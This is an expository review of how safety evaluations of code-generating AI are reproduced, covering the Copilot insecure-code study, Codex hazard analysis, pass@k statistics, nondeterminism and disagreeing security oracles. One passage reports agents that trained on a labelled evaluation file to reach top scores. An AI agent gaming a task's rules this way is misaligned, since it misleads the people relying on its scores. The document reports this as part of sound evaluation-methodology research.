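# Reproducibility and Responsibility in Safety Evaluations of Code-Generating AI Systems

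## What is evaluated and what it means to repeat an evaluation

Code-generating systems are language models, and agents built on them, that write, edit or run code. A safety evaluation of such a system tests whether its code or actions could cause harm, rather than how well it programs. Developers, university researchers and government institutes run these tests. Other people rely on the results, but they have little reason to trust a result that no other team can reproduce.

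A programmer writing the login page of a web application might type the opening lines and have a coding assistant propose the rest, which looks up the name a visitor entered in a database. The assistant may build the database query by pasting the visitor's text into a string of SQL, the language used to query databases. The page then works for ordinary visitors, but a visitor who enters a quotation mark followed by some SQL changes the query, and may get in without a password or delete records. The standard way to prevent this attack, called SQL injection, is to pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value that cannot alter the query.

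Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used a login page in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* to show how one might test for this. They gave the unfinished program to GitHub Copilot, which completes code inside the programmer's editor, and built a program from its top-ranked suggestion. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyser that searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. Their chosen checks, which cover 153 security properties, flagged the lines that built the query as open to injection.

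### The parts of an evaluation

Pearce and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment with 89 unfinished programs. It has the same parts as the login test, and a team would need all of those parts to repeat it.

| Part | What it is | In the study by Pearce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The system under test | Copilot's technical preview of 2021, with no version number |
| Prompt | What the model receives | An unfinished program that a naive completion could make insecure |
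| Sampling | The number of outputs and the settings that govern them | Up to 25 suggestions per prompt, at undisclosed default settings |
| Harness | The software that delivers tasks and collects outputs | Requests by hand in the editor, then Python scripts |
| Environment | The machine and software around the test | One PC with Ubuntu 20.04, Python 3.8.10 and gcc 9.3.0 |
| Oracle | The procedure that passes or fails an output | CodeQL 2.5.7, or the researchers' own reading of the code |
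| Summary statistic | The number that condenses the verdicts | The share of valid programs with the weakness, and whether the top-ranked one had it |

Nobody outside GitHub could fill in the rows for model and sampling. Copilot had no version number to cite. Users could override settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely continuations, but they couldn't see the defaults.

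Other choices that seem minor also affect the result. The scripts repaired suggestions that were missing only a brace to compile and discarded those with worse faults. For each prompt, the oracle checked only for the weakness it targeted, although a poor login function can easily have two. If Copilot stopped before the query it was building reached the database, the program counted as safe. The team did not test whether the code worked, so updating a record when the prompt called for deleting it did not affect the verdict. The headline figure, about 40% of 1,689 programs vulnerable, is therefore a rate for prompts that invite a particular mistake, not an estimate of how often Copilot's everyday suggestions are insecure.

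CodeQL's finding on the login page corresponds to CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a type of flaw. Pearce and colleagues did not examine whether an attacker could exploit a given instance.

The catalogue is a tree with four levels: pillar, class, base and variant. Pearce and colleagues illustrate it with a few lines of C that read the number of items in a shopping list from the user and reserve memory for them without checking the number. In increasingly specific terms, the flaw is improper input validation (CWE-20, a class), failure to validate a quantity (CWE-1284, a base) and excessive memory allocation (CWE-789, a variant). If the user enters a negative number, the same lines also produce an integer wraparound (CWE-190). Two evaluators can therefore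 agree about every line of a program and still report different weaknesses, unless they decide beforehand which entries count. Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and dropped seven, mostly because they can't be identified from a single source file.

### The Codex paper and the hazard analysis

The Copilot study answered a call that OpenAI researchers Chen, Tworek and colleagues had made a month earlier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their paper introduced Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public GitHub code. A production version of Codex powered Copilot. Most of the paper is about whether the generated code works. The researchers wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, called HumanEval, and ran each generated program against unit tests, which check a function's output on chosen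 inputs. Since generated code can damage the machine that runs it, they ran it in a sandbox that emulated the host's resources and blocked network connections.

Their summary statistic, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests for a problem. To estimate it they drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c samples that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

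pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n include no working program. With 10 samples of which 2 work, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Chen and colleagues show that computing it directly from the success rate of 0.2, as 1 − 0.8⁵, is a biased estimator; here it gives 67%. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. This difference also matters for safety, because a programmer who accepts the first suggestion uses only one sample, while someone who wants a working exploit can ask a hundred times.

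The paper closes by discussing hazards, including over-reliance, bias, insecure code and help with cybercrime. Pearce and colleagues report that, on insecure code, the OpenAI team examined only weak cryptographic settings, such as short RSA keys, and recommended a larger study of the most common vulnerabilities.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method behind OpenAI's hazard discussion. In hazard analysis, which comes from safety-critical engineering, analysts list the ways a system could do damage and the conditions that would lead to each, then rank the hazards. The usual procedure assumes that the analysts know what the system can do. Nobody yet knew that about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues first evaluated its capabilities, using prompts that called for increasingly complex reasoning. Codex handled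 relations among two or three variables but did poorly with four or more. It produced no correct solution to any task that needed synchronisation between concurrent processes.

Using that baseline, the analyst examines six groups of hazard sources: applications, alignment with the user's intentions, system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. For each hazard, the analyst identifies possible triggers and consequences, then assigns a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together, these two ratings form the Hazard Risk Index, which determines the decision, from "acceptable without review" to stopping operations immediately. The analyst then names a control, estimates the index with the control in place, and states how to verify that the control works.

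In one row of their illustrative table, Khlaaf and colleagues consider a programmer whose code already has a bug and an assistant that adds further defects when completing it. They rated this 2B, which on their scale means that operations must stop. Static analysis, targeted training and documentation improve the rating to 2C, which is still "undesirable" and needs a decision by senior management. Another row concerns people who use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. They rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. That rating holds only as long as this finding about Codex's capability does, so the prescribed verification is continuous re-evaluation.

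The framework is much more useful for deciding what to measure than for measuring it. Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data to assign numerical probabilities, so they used qualitative grades, and they said that how mitigations affect the index was an open question. A second team could follow every step and arrive at 2C where OpenAI arrived at 2B, and there is no agreed way to settle the difference.

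### Four questions called safety

Evaluators now use the word "safety" for at least four questions about a code-generating system:

- Does it write insecure code for a user who means no harm? The Copilot study asks this.
- Does it comply when a user requests malicious code? CyberSecEval, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, includes requests for help with cyberattacks and measures how often a model goes along with them.
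- Could it carry out dangerous cyber operations if somebody directed it to? Cybench, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), sets agents tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a hidden string.
- Does it do damage when it acts as an agent, with tools and permissions of its own? RedCode, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), tests among other things whether code agents carry out risky operations inside a container.

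The Codex paper shows that answering one of these questions does not answer another. Chen and colleagues found that Codex could produce vulnerable code, but they also judged from their tests that it did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". A reader who saw only one of these results might have called the model safe or dangerous, depending on which result it was.

Whether a model complies with a harmful request does not show whether it is capable of fulfilling it. A model may agree to write malware but produce code that does not run. A count of refusals would record this as a safety failure, even though the output helps nobody. Another model may refuse every such request but still be able to write working malware for anyone who can disguise the request or remove the refusal training.

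A system's default behavior also differs from what it can do. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. They also found that this gap grew with model size. A capability score from clean prompts would not reveal this gap. Tests of single completions also can't show whether an agent would misuse a shell or delete files, because they don't give the system access to either.

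Scores on the four kinds of test may well correlate across models, but researchers would have to measure that correlation before relying on it. Even then, it would not justify a claim about a particular system.

### What counts as the same result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose materials or results have passed a check, and its definitions are the usual reference. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original team's artefacts, meaning the code, data and other digital objects from the study. It is replicable if an independent group can obtain it with artefacts that the group developed entirely by itself. A researcher who reliably repeats her own computation has shown only repeatability. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, the society swapped the meanings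 of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round. Badges issued after May 15 of that year follow the new usage.

ACM's longer wording, given in full in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), requires agreement "with stated precision". For reproducibility, it also requires the same measuring system and operating conditions. The precision clause matters because language models usually return different outputs to the same prompt, so an exact match is the wrong requirement. When Angermeir and colleagues reran published studies, they repeated each experiment up to 30 times, budget permitting, and checked whether the original figure lay within the 95% interval of their own results.

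The same conditions are harder to recreate with a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's servers. Suppose a team has the original prompts, scripts and analyser, but the developer has since updated the model. The rerun is not strictly a reproduction, because the conditions have changed, nor is it a replication, because the team built none of the materials itself. Angermeir and colleagues concluded that their reruns of studies on commercial models fitted neither definition, and they used the two terms interchangeably.

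One problem is that the definitions suit laboratory work in which the specimen stays the same while people and instruments change. In the Copilot study, CodeQL is the instrument and Copilot is the specimen. If a later version of Copilot produces insecure code at a different rate, both measurements may be correct.

Repetitions of an evaluation differ in which parts they hold fixed. The least demanding kind keeps the saved outputs and reruns only the scoring. To allow this, Pearce and colleagues archived every suggestion for every prompt, warning that Copilot's outputs were "not directly reproducible". Anyone can run the same version of CodeQL on that archive and should get the same verdicts wherever CodeQL was used for the original scoring. Rescoring can expose a faulty script, a miscount or a dubious judgement by a human marker, but it gives no information about the model as it is today.

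A team can instead keep the prompts and generate the outputs again. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) reran scenarios from the original study on Copilot, including three SQL injection prompts, and compared the new counts with the old. Its subtitle is "A Targeted Replication Study", though under ACM's current definitions a test that reuses the original prompts is closer to a reproduction. If the results of such a test differ from the original, the cause may be chance in the sampling, a change in the model or a difference in the harness. Repeated runs can put bounds on the effect of chance. To separate the other two causes, the team must be able to hold the model fixed, which Copilot's users could not do.

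The most demanding kind of repetition tests the same claim with new materials, such as other prompts and perhaps another analyser, written by people who did not start from the original files. The Copilot study comes close to this. Chen and colleagues had reported, from a few cryptographic settings, that Codex models can suggest insecure code. Pearce and colleagues built their own scenarios around 18 other software weaknesses and a handful of hardware ones, tested a product descended from those models, and reached the same conclusion. Such agreement supports the general claim far better than any number of reruns of the original prompts. It does little to confirm a particular percentage, since a new set of prompts will have its own rate of insecure completions even if the model has not changed.

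## Model versions, prompts and repeated sampling

A team needs far more than the model's name to rerun an evaluation on the same model. Tracing one request from the script to the saved file shows what other information the team needs.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used 100 samples per task from each of 32 models. The prompts come from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in five languages, including C, Go and Python. Each prompt is an unfinished program with some imports, a function signature and a comment explaining the function's purpose, and the model has to write the body. One test checks whether the program works, and another runs it on an input crafted to trigger a particular weakness. The paper describes its settings in enough detail to follow.

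### The settings behind one request

The script begins by naming a model. "gpt-4o" is an alias, which OpenAI can point at a newer version, while "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" is a fixed snapshot identified by its date. The difference matters because updates change scores. Santos de Moura and colleagues summarise a 2023 comparison in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. Some results improved and others got worse. OpenAI says that it makes no changes to a snapshot that would affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice.

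Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and many companies then host the same model under the same name but run it differently. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists the inference engine (the software that runs the model), tokenisation, batching and numerical routines among the things that vary without any intent to deceive. A host may also quantise the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, without making this clear to customers. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), providers may also rewrite prompts, change decoding defaults or add safety layers of their own. A refusal rate measured through an added safety layer describes the host's service, and the model alone might refuse much less.

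A team can fix every setting it controls and still not know which build of a model it tested. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the model names and agent versions for 584 runs, but each host chose which build to serve, and they have no record of it. Outside audits help somewhat. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each returned text would be if the advertised model had written it. When a host substituted another model for 10% of responses, the method detected this with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings. Benchmark scores are a weaker check because, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes, a low score could come from either a higher temperature or a different model when the host doesn't disclose its temperature.

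Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 20 open-weight models on their own cluster instead of using outside hosts. To fit the models into memory, they used the vendors' official quantised versions, mostly in an 8-bit format, with a 4-bit format for three Kimi models. They justify this with earlier work showing that official quantisation preserves functional scores. That is decent evidence that the code still works as well, but security scores could in principle change even if functional scores don't, so evaluations should record the quantised version used.

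The prompt can also affect the results. In a commercial coding assistant, the model first reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor writes and can revise. A researcher who calls the model directly writes these instructions or leaves them out. A single line in the task itself can also determine whether the code passes a security test. Some CWEval tasks involve reading YAML, a text format common in configuration files. In Python, the file given to the model already imports a loader that is unsafe for text from untrusted sources. Most of the Python programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected used this loader and failed the security test. About one in five called the safe loader instead, and all of those passed.

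CWEval also includes a version of each prompt with an added instruction to write secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues used only the plain version, because developers often don't ask for security explicitly, and left the other for future work. Their rates therefore don't show how much the instruction would help, and a better score obtained with it would come from a different experiment.

A request also includes the temperature, reasoning effort and token budget. Santos de Moura and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, except with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accept only their default of 1. Changing the temperature can affect scores substantially or hardly at all. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2,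 scored 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before answering. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left it unset, which for two of their models meant the highest level, so rerunning the study at "medium" would test a different configuration. The token budget caps the length of the whole response, including the reasoning. CWEval's original limit was 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words). Reasoning models can use that many before writing any code, and would then score as if they could not program. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536, or half that for two models that could not handle as many.

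When the response arrives, the script should save more than the code. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, built an open-source framework that stores these fields for every program:

- For the request: client, model, temperature, top-p (a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens), maximum tokens, and the frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition.
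- For the response: timestamp, output text, response and request identifiers, finish reason, latency, output tokens and total tokens.

The finish reason, which is easy to overlook, shows whether the model completed the program or the token limit cut it off. For current models, the list should also include at least the reasoning effort, the host and the quantisation.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

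A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but the output often varies between runs.

The problem starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

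Such an error changes the text only when two tokens are close to a tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one case where a model answered the same question twice and the answers diverged at a single word. One run had "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while the other had "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so each answer continued from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several processor types and batch sizes, with negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

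Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of a sum changes between two identical requests mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its numerical routines split up a sum differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a customer controls only their own. A more common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once and their timing varies. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same answer each time.

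For its best-known measurement, the lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It received 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the work. When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical, according to an OpenAI community forum post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

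Hardware also affects results. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the easy problems of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench had a standard deviation across configurations of 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was below 0.4 points for all four models. The largest standard deviation was 9.15 points, for a reasoning model on competition mathematics in BF16, and it fell to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Reasoning models vary more because they write long chains of text, so an early difference can affect more of what follows.

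A random seed alone doesn't guarantee identical outputs. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random draws made when the temperature is above zero, but the arithmetic also has to be stable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an inference engine with a deterministic mode that does both. In 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same output for a given prompt. The deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34%, and at that date it worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It also requires control of the server, which customers of closed models don't have.

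Determinism would also do little for most safety evaluations, because they aim to estimate how often a model writes insecure code, and one repeatable answer per task is a poor estimate of that. Yuan and colleagues recommend taking many samples at a non-zero temperature and reporting error bars. They recommend 32-bit greedy decoding only for teams that have the resources for just one run.

### Counting working and secure programs

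With many samples per task, an evaluator can apply the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues twice. Let n be the number of samples for a task, p the number that pass the functional test, and b the number that pass both the functional and the security test. Then, for that task:

func@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

The first is the chance that at least one of k samples works. The second is the chance that at least one both works and is secure. The benchmark score is the average of each over all tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues take two further measures from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues:

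functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

Suppose that of 10 samples for one task, 8 work and 5 of those are also secure.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| func@k | 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 | 1 − 0/252 = 1 |
| func-sec@k | 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 | 1 − 1/252 = 251/252 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 1/252, about 0.004 |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

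At k = 5, func@k is exactly 1 because only two samples fail, so any five must include a working one. The gap has almost disappeared, even though three of the eight working programs are still insecure.

The k = 1 column is the relevant one for estimating how much insecure code will reach users who take the first suggestion. Results at large k show whether the model can write a secure solution at all. That is useful to a developer deciding whether better training could bring out that ability, or to a team with a reliable way to pick out the secure program, but not to users who can't tell which of five programs is safe.

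If someone keeps all five programs, the same counts give a chance of 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5), or about 92%, that at least one works but is insecure. The chance that all five work and are secure is C(5, 5)/C(10, 5), or 0.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues report this kind of all-or-nothing score, which they call pass^k, beside pass@k. For an agent that does the same job every day, pass^k is closer than pass@k to what the owner needs to know.

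The choice of k can change a study's conclusion. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a significantly narrower gap for Google's newest flagship model than for Google's first at k = 50, but not at k = 1.

The gap can also be small because few programs work. If only one program in ten works and that one is insecure, the gap at k = 1 is only 0.1, while the conditional vulnerability rate is 100%. But this rate is undefined when no program works, and if an evaluator pools tasks by adding up p and b, the tasks that the model solves most often dominate the result. Publishing func@k and func-sec@k as well lets readers see which of the two changed.

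### Confidence intervals and clustering by task

These scores are estimates, and a 95% confidence interval indicates their precision. If a team repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The width of the interval depends on the number of independent observations, which is often counted incorrectly in evaluations of generated code.

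With 100 samples for each of 119 tasks, a model produces 11,900 programs, but these are not independent observations. If a model misunderstands a task, it will probably fail most of the 100 attempts for the same reason, so the later failures add very little information. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Treating every program as independent gives a score of 50% with an interval of about ±0.9 percentage points. The interval should be about ±9 points, because the study has only 119 independent observations, one per task.

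To cluster by task, an evaluator first averages the samples within each task, which gives one score xᵢ per task, and then computes the standard error from the T task scores and their mean x̄:

SE = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (T(T − 1)) ]

The 95% interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error. Comparing two models tested on the same tasks requires taking the difference between their results on each task and applying the formula to those differences. The effect of tasks that are hard for both models then largely cancels out, which usually narrows the interval. Santos de Moura and colleagues do the equivalent with a regression that allows results from the same task to be correlated, so their significance tests use 119 clusters.

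Even this may overstate the precision of the results. Fifteen of CWEval's 31 weaknesses appear in all five languages, and a model that fails to remove line breaks before writing to a log in Python may well make the same mistake in Go. An evaluator who suspects this can cluster by weakness, which gives fewer clusters and probably a wider interval. Scores for single weaknesses are even less reliable. Several are based on one or two tasks, and Santos de Moura and colleagues rightly present them as observations about those tasks.

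Repeated sampling can reduce the variance of a score only up to a limit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), an analysis of 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each, splits this variance into a part from decoding, which averages out over repeated runs, and a part from the finite choice of problems, which does not. If μ is the average variance within a problem and σ² the variance between problems, the variance with N problems and R runs is (σ² + μ/R)/N. Adding runs can therefore reduce the single-run variance by a factor of at most 1 + μ/σ². With illustrative values of 0.05 for μ and 0.20 for σ², that factor is 1.25, so unlimited repetition would shorten the confidence interval by only about 11%. Adding new problems would shorten it far more, because the whole variance is divided by N.

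That argument applies to claims about tasks in general. If a team wants to know whether one model beats another on these particular tasks, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error and repeated runs matter a lot.

### How much coding-agent scores vary between runs

Coding agents read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps, so small differences can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that an agent must fix. They compared two attempts by one model at the same issue, both at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One agent guessed which file to look in and later inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

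Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. *AgentLens* (2026), *AgentSWE* (2026) and *EvoWeb* (2026) also repeated agent evaluations, but with fewer runs.

| Study | Repeats | Spread between runs |
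|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 for each of 12 set-ups | Highest and lowest run 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart; standard deviation 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 52 for each of 6 agent-model pairs | Median standard deviation 0.0107 AUC |
| *AgentLens* | 5 of one set-up | Standard deviation 0.94 on a 100-point scale |
| *AgentSWE* | 4 or 5 on each of 5 benchmarks | Standard deviation from 4.5 to 20.8, depending on the benchmark |
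| *EvoWeb* | 3 per closed model, 1 per open model | Gaps of about 0.01 too small to rank models |

The rows use different scales and tasks, and agents also depend on the machines and tools they run with, so we can't derive a general figure for "agent noise" from them. They do show that a two-point lead from single runs deserves little trust. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, one agent's runs typically diverged at the 56th token instead of the 5th, but the scores varied about as much as before, and sometimes more.

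How many runs are enough? For two agents with a standard deviation of σ between runs, a standard approximation for detecting a true difference of δ is

runs per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where the constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs and a one-point difference 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka needed many more. The averages of their six pairs spanned only 0.0095 AUC, less than the typical spread within one pair, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pair ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

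Overall scores can stay steady across repeated runs while results on individual tests vary. The five runs in *AgentLens* had nearly the same overall score, but only 15 of the 32 test points passed every time. One failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. This variation matters more for safety than for rankings. If one of the mixed points tests whether an agent avoids deleting a user's files, a pass in a single run may be luck.

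Three runs can give a fair idea of an agent's average performance but still be close to useless for detecting rare behaviour such as cheating. In 10 of their 312 main runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the delivered code broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores. If every run had the same 3.2% chance of a violation, a team that made three runs would see none about 91% of the time, and would need 92 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

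### What remains checkable after a model is withdrawn

Google no longer serves Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Santos de Moura and colleagues included both models by reusing results that CWEval's creators had saved. If the generated programs are saved, a later team can repeat the original scoring, write a test for another weakness and run it on the old code, compute func-sec@k for any k up to the original n, or cluster the results differently. If only the pass and fail verdicts are saved, the team can redo the statistics but cannot check the verdicts.

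The team can no longer run any analysis that needs new responses from the model. It can't test whether a security reminder would have helped, draw more samples to narrow an uncertainty interval, or determine whether a strange result came from the model or from an unrecorded setting.

Results from open-weight models are easier to reproduce, provided that someone keeps the exact checkpoint (including the quantised version, if the study used one) and records the inference engine, its version and the hardware. The method in *API-TAIL* needs only the returned text and the weights of the claimed model, so in principle a team could also use it to check whether that model plausibly generated old outputs. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a withdrawn closed model. They have the snapshot name, timestamps and response identifiers, but only the developer can match those against its logs, if it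 still has them.

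## How a verdict of safe or unsafe is reached

A later team can reuse saved outputs only if it knows how the original evaluators judged them. The oracle, which decides whether a program is safe, is usually a static analyser, a security test that runs the program on an attack input, a human reviewer, or a language model acting as judge. These often disagree about the same program, so a rate of insecure code means little unless we know which oracle was used.

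### One function under four oracles

This Python function writes an incoming message to a log:

```python
def record(log, timestamp, msg):
    log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

Code that inserts a message into a log entry unchanged works, but a sender can put a line break in the message and follow it with text in the format of another entry. The log then shows an event that never happened, which helps an intruder mislead whoever investigates later. This weakness is called log injection (CWE-117), and the usual fix is to remove or escape line breaks before writing to the log. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the weakness in nearly all the working code that their 32 models wrote for the log tasks. The insecure Python samples inserted the message unchanged.

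Whether a static analyser flags this function depends on the rule. A rule that flags any variable written to a log would catch it, along with many harmless functions. A stricter rule might have to trace the value back to an untrusted source such as a web request, and these two lines don't show where `msg` comes from. According to *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating flaws in generated code, analysers are good at flagging dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

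Small rewrites of a program can also change an analyser's verdict. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule that detects careless checks of web addresses by looking for certain text comparisons, such as `startswith` and `endswith`. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

A security test would call the function with a message such as `hello\n[09:15] Received: backup complete` and count the log entries. Two entries mean that the attack worked, however the function was written. But the verdict covers only the inputs tried. A version that removes `\n` but leaves the carriage return `\r`, which some software also treats as a line ending, would pass this test. The test also needs runnable code with its libraries installed, while some analysers can handle fragments.

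A human reviewer can read the surrounding program, find out whether strangers control `msg`, and recognise flaws that no rule or test covers. Two reviewers may still disagree, since one might fail the function on sight while another assumes that its callers remove line breaks and passes it. Either verdict is defensible unless the protocol states what to assume about callers. Review is also too slow to cover all 380,800 programs in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

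A model judge also reads code in context and costs much less. It might infer from the word "Received" that the message comes from outside. But if it only reads the code, it can approve a program that crashes or accept a check that looks right but doesn't work. Its verdict can change with its prompt and version, as can the output of the model under test.

| Oracle | What another team needs in order to repeat the verdict |
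|---|---|
| Static analysis | Tool and version, every rule enabled (including custom ones), how alarms map to CWE entries, what happens to files that don't parse |
| Security test | Attack inputs, expected outcomes, time limits, versions of the compiler or interpreter and libraries |
| Human review | Instructions, assumptions about callers, number and expertise of reviewers, each reviewer's verdicts, how they settled disagreements |
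| Model judge | Model snapshot and settings, full prompt, exactly what material it received, raw responses, how software turned them into verdicts |

An evaluation that uses static analysis needs to report which rules it ran as well as which tool. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) lists 41 CodeQL rules, including 29 official ones and 12 from earlier benchmarks that fit particular scenarios. A team that ran only the official rules could get a different score. The paper also calls its score a "proxy" for security, which seems right.

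The record should also include the benchmark version. SecurityEval, a set of Python prompts, had 130 tasks at publication and 121 in the version described in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024). CodeSecEval, a related benchmark, has 255 tasks in *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) but 180 in a 2026 study that used it.

### How far the oracles disagree

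Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, compared static analysis with human review on the original 130 prompts, which cover 75 weaknesses. They gave every prompt to Copilot and to InCoder, an open model, then checked the generated code for the weakness each prompt targeted, using CodeQL, Bandit (a Python analyser) and manual review.

| Oracle | Copilot programs with the targeted weakness | InCoder programs with the targeted weakness |
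|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 24 (18.46%) | 20 (15.38%) |
| Bandit | 14 (10.77%) | 12 (9.23%) |
| Manual inspection | 96 (73.84%) | 88 (67.69%) |

Even if every CodeQL alarm was correct, the tool caught at most a quarter of the flawed Copilot programs that the researchers found by hand. It missed the rest even though 36 of the prompts came from its own documentation.

Some of the difference between the CodeQL and manual figures may come from how alarms were counted. An alarm counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's, so a correct alarm under a broader or narrower entry would have counted as a miss. The manual figure is also open to question, because Siddiq and Santos don't report how many reviewers inspected the code or how often they agreed. They meant the exercise only as a demonstration of their dataset. It is good evidence that code can be unsafe even when CodeQL raises no alarm,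 but weak evidence for any exact miss rate.

CyberSecEval's detector did much better in its makers' own check. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote 189 rules for 50 weaknesses in eight languages, then labelled 50 model completions per language by hand. The detector had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of its alarms were right, and a recall of 79%, meaning that it caught 79% of the insecure completions. With both numbers, a reader can correct a reported rate:

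estimated true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Bhatt and colleagues report insecure code in 30% of test cases on average. The correction raises this to about 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79), provided the labelled sample resembles the rest.

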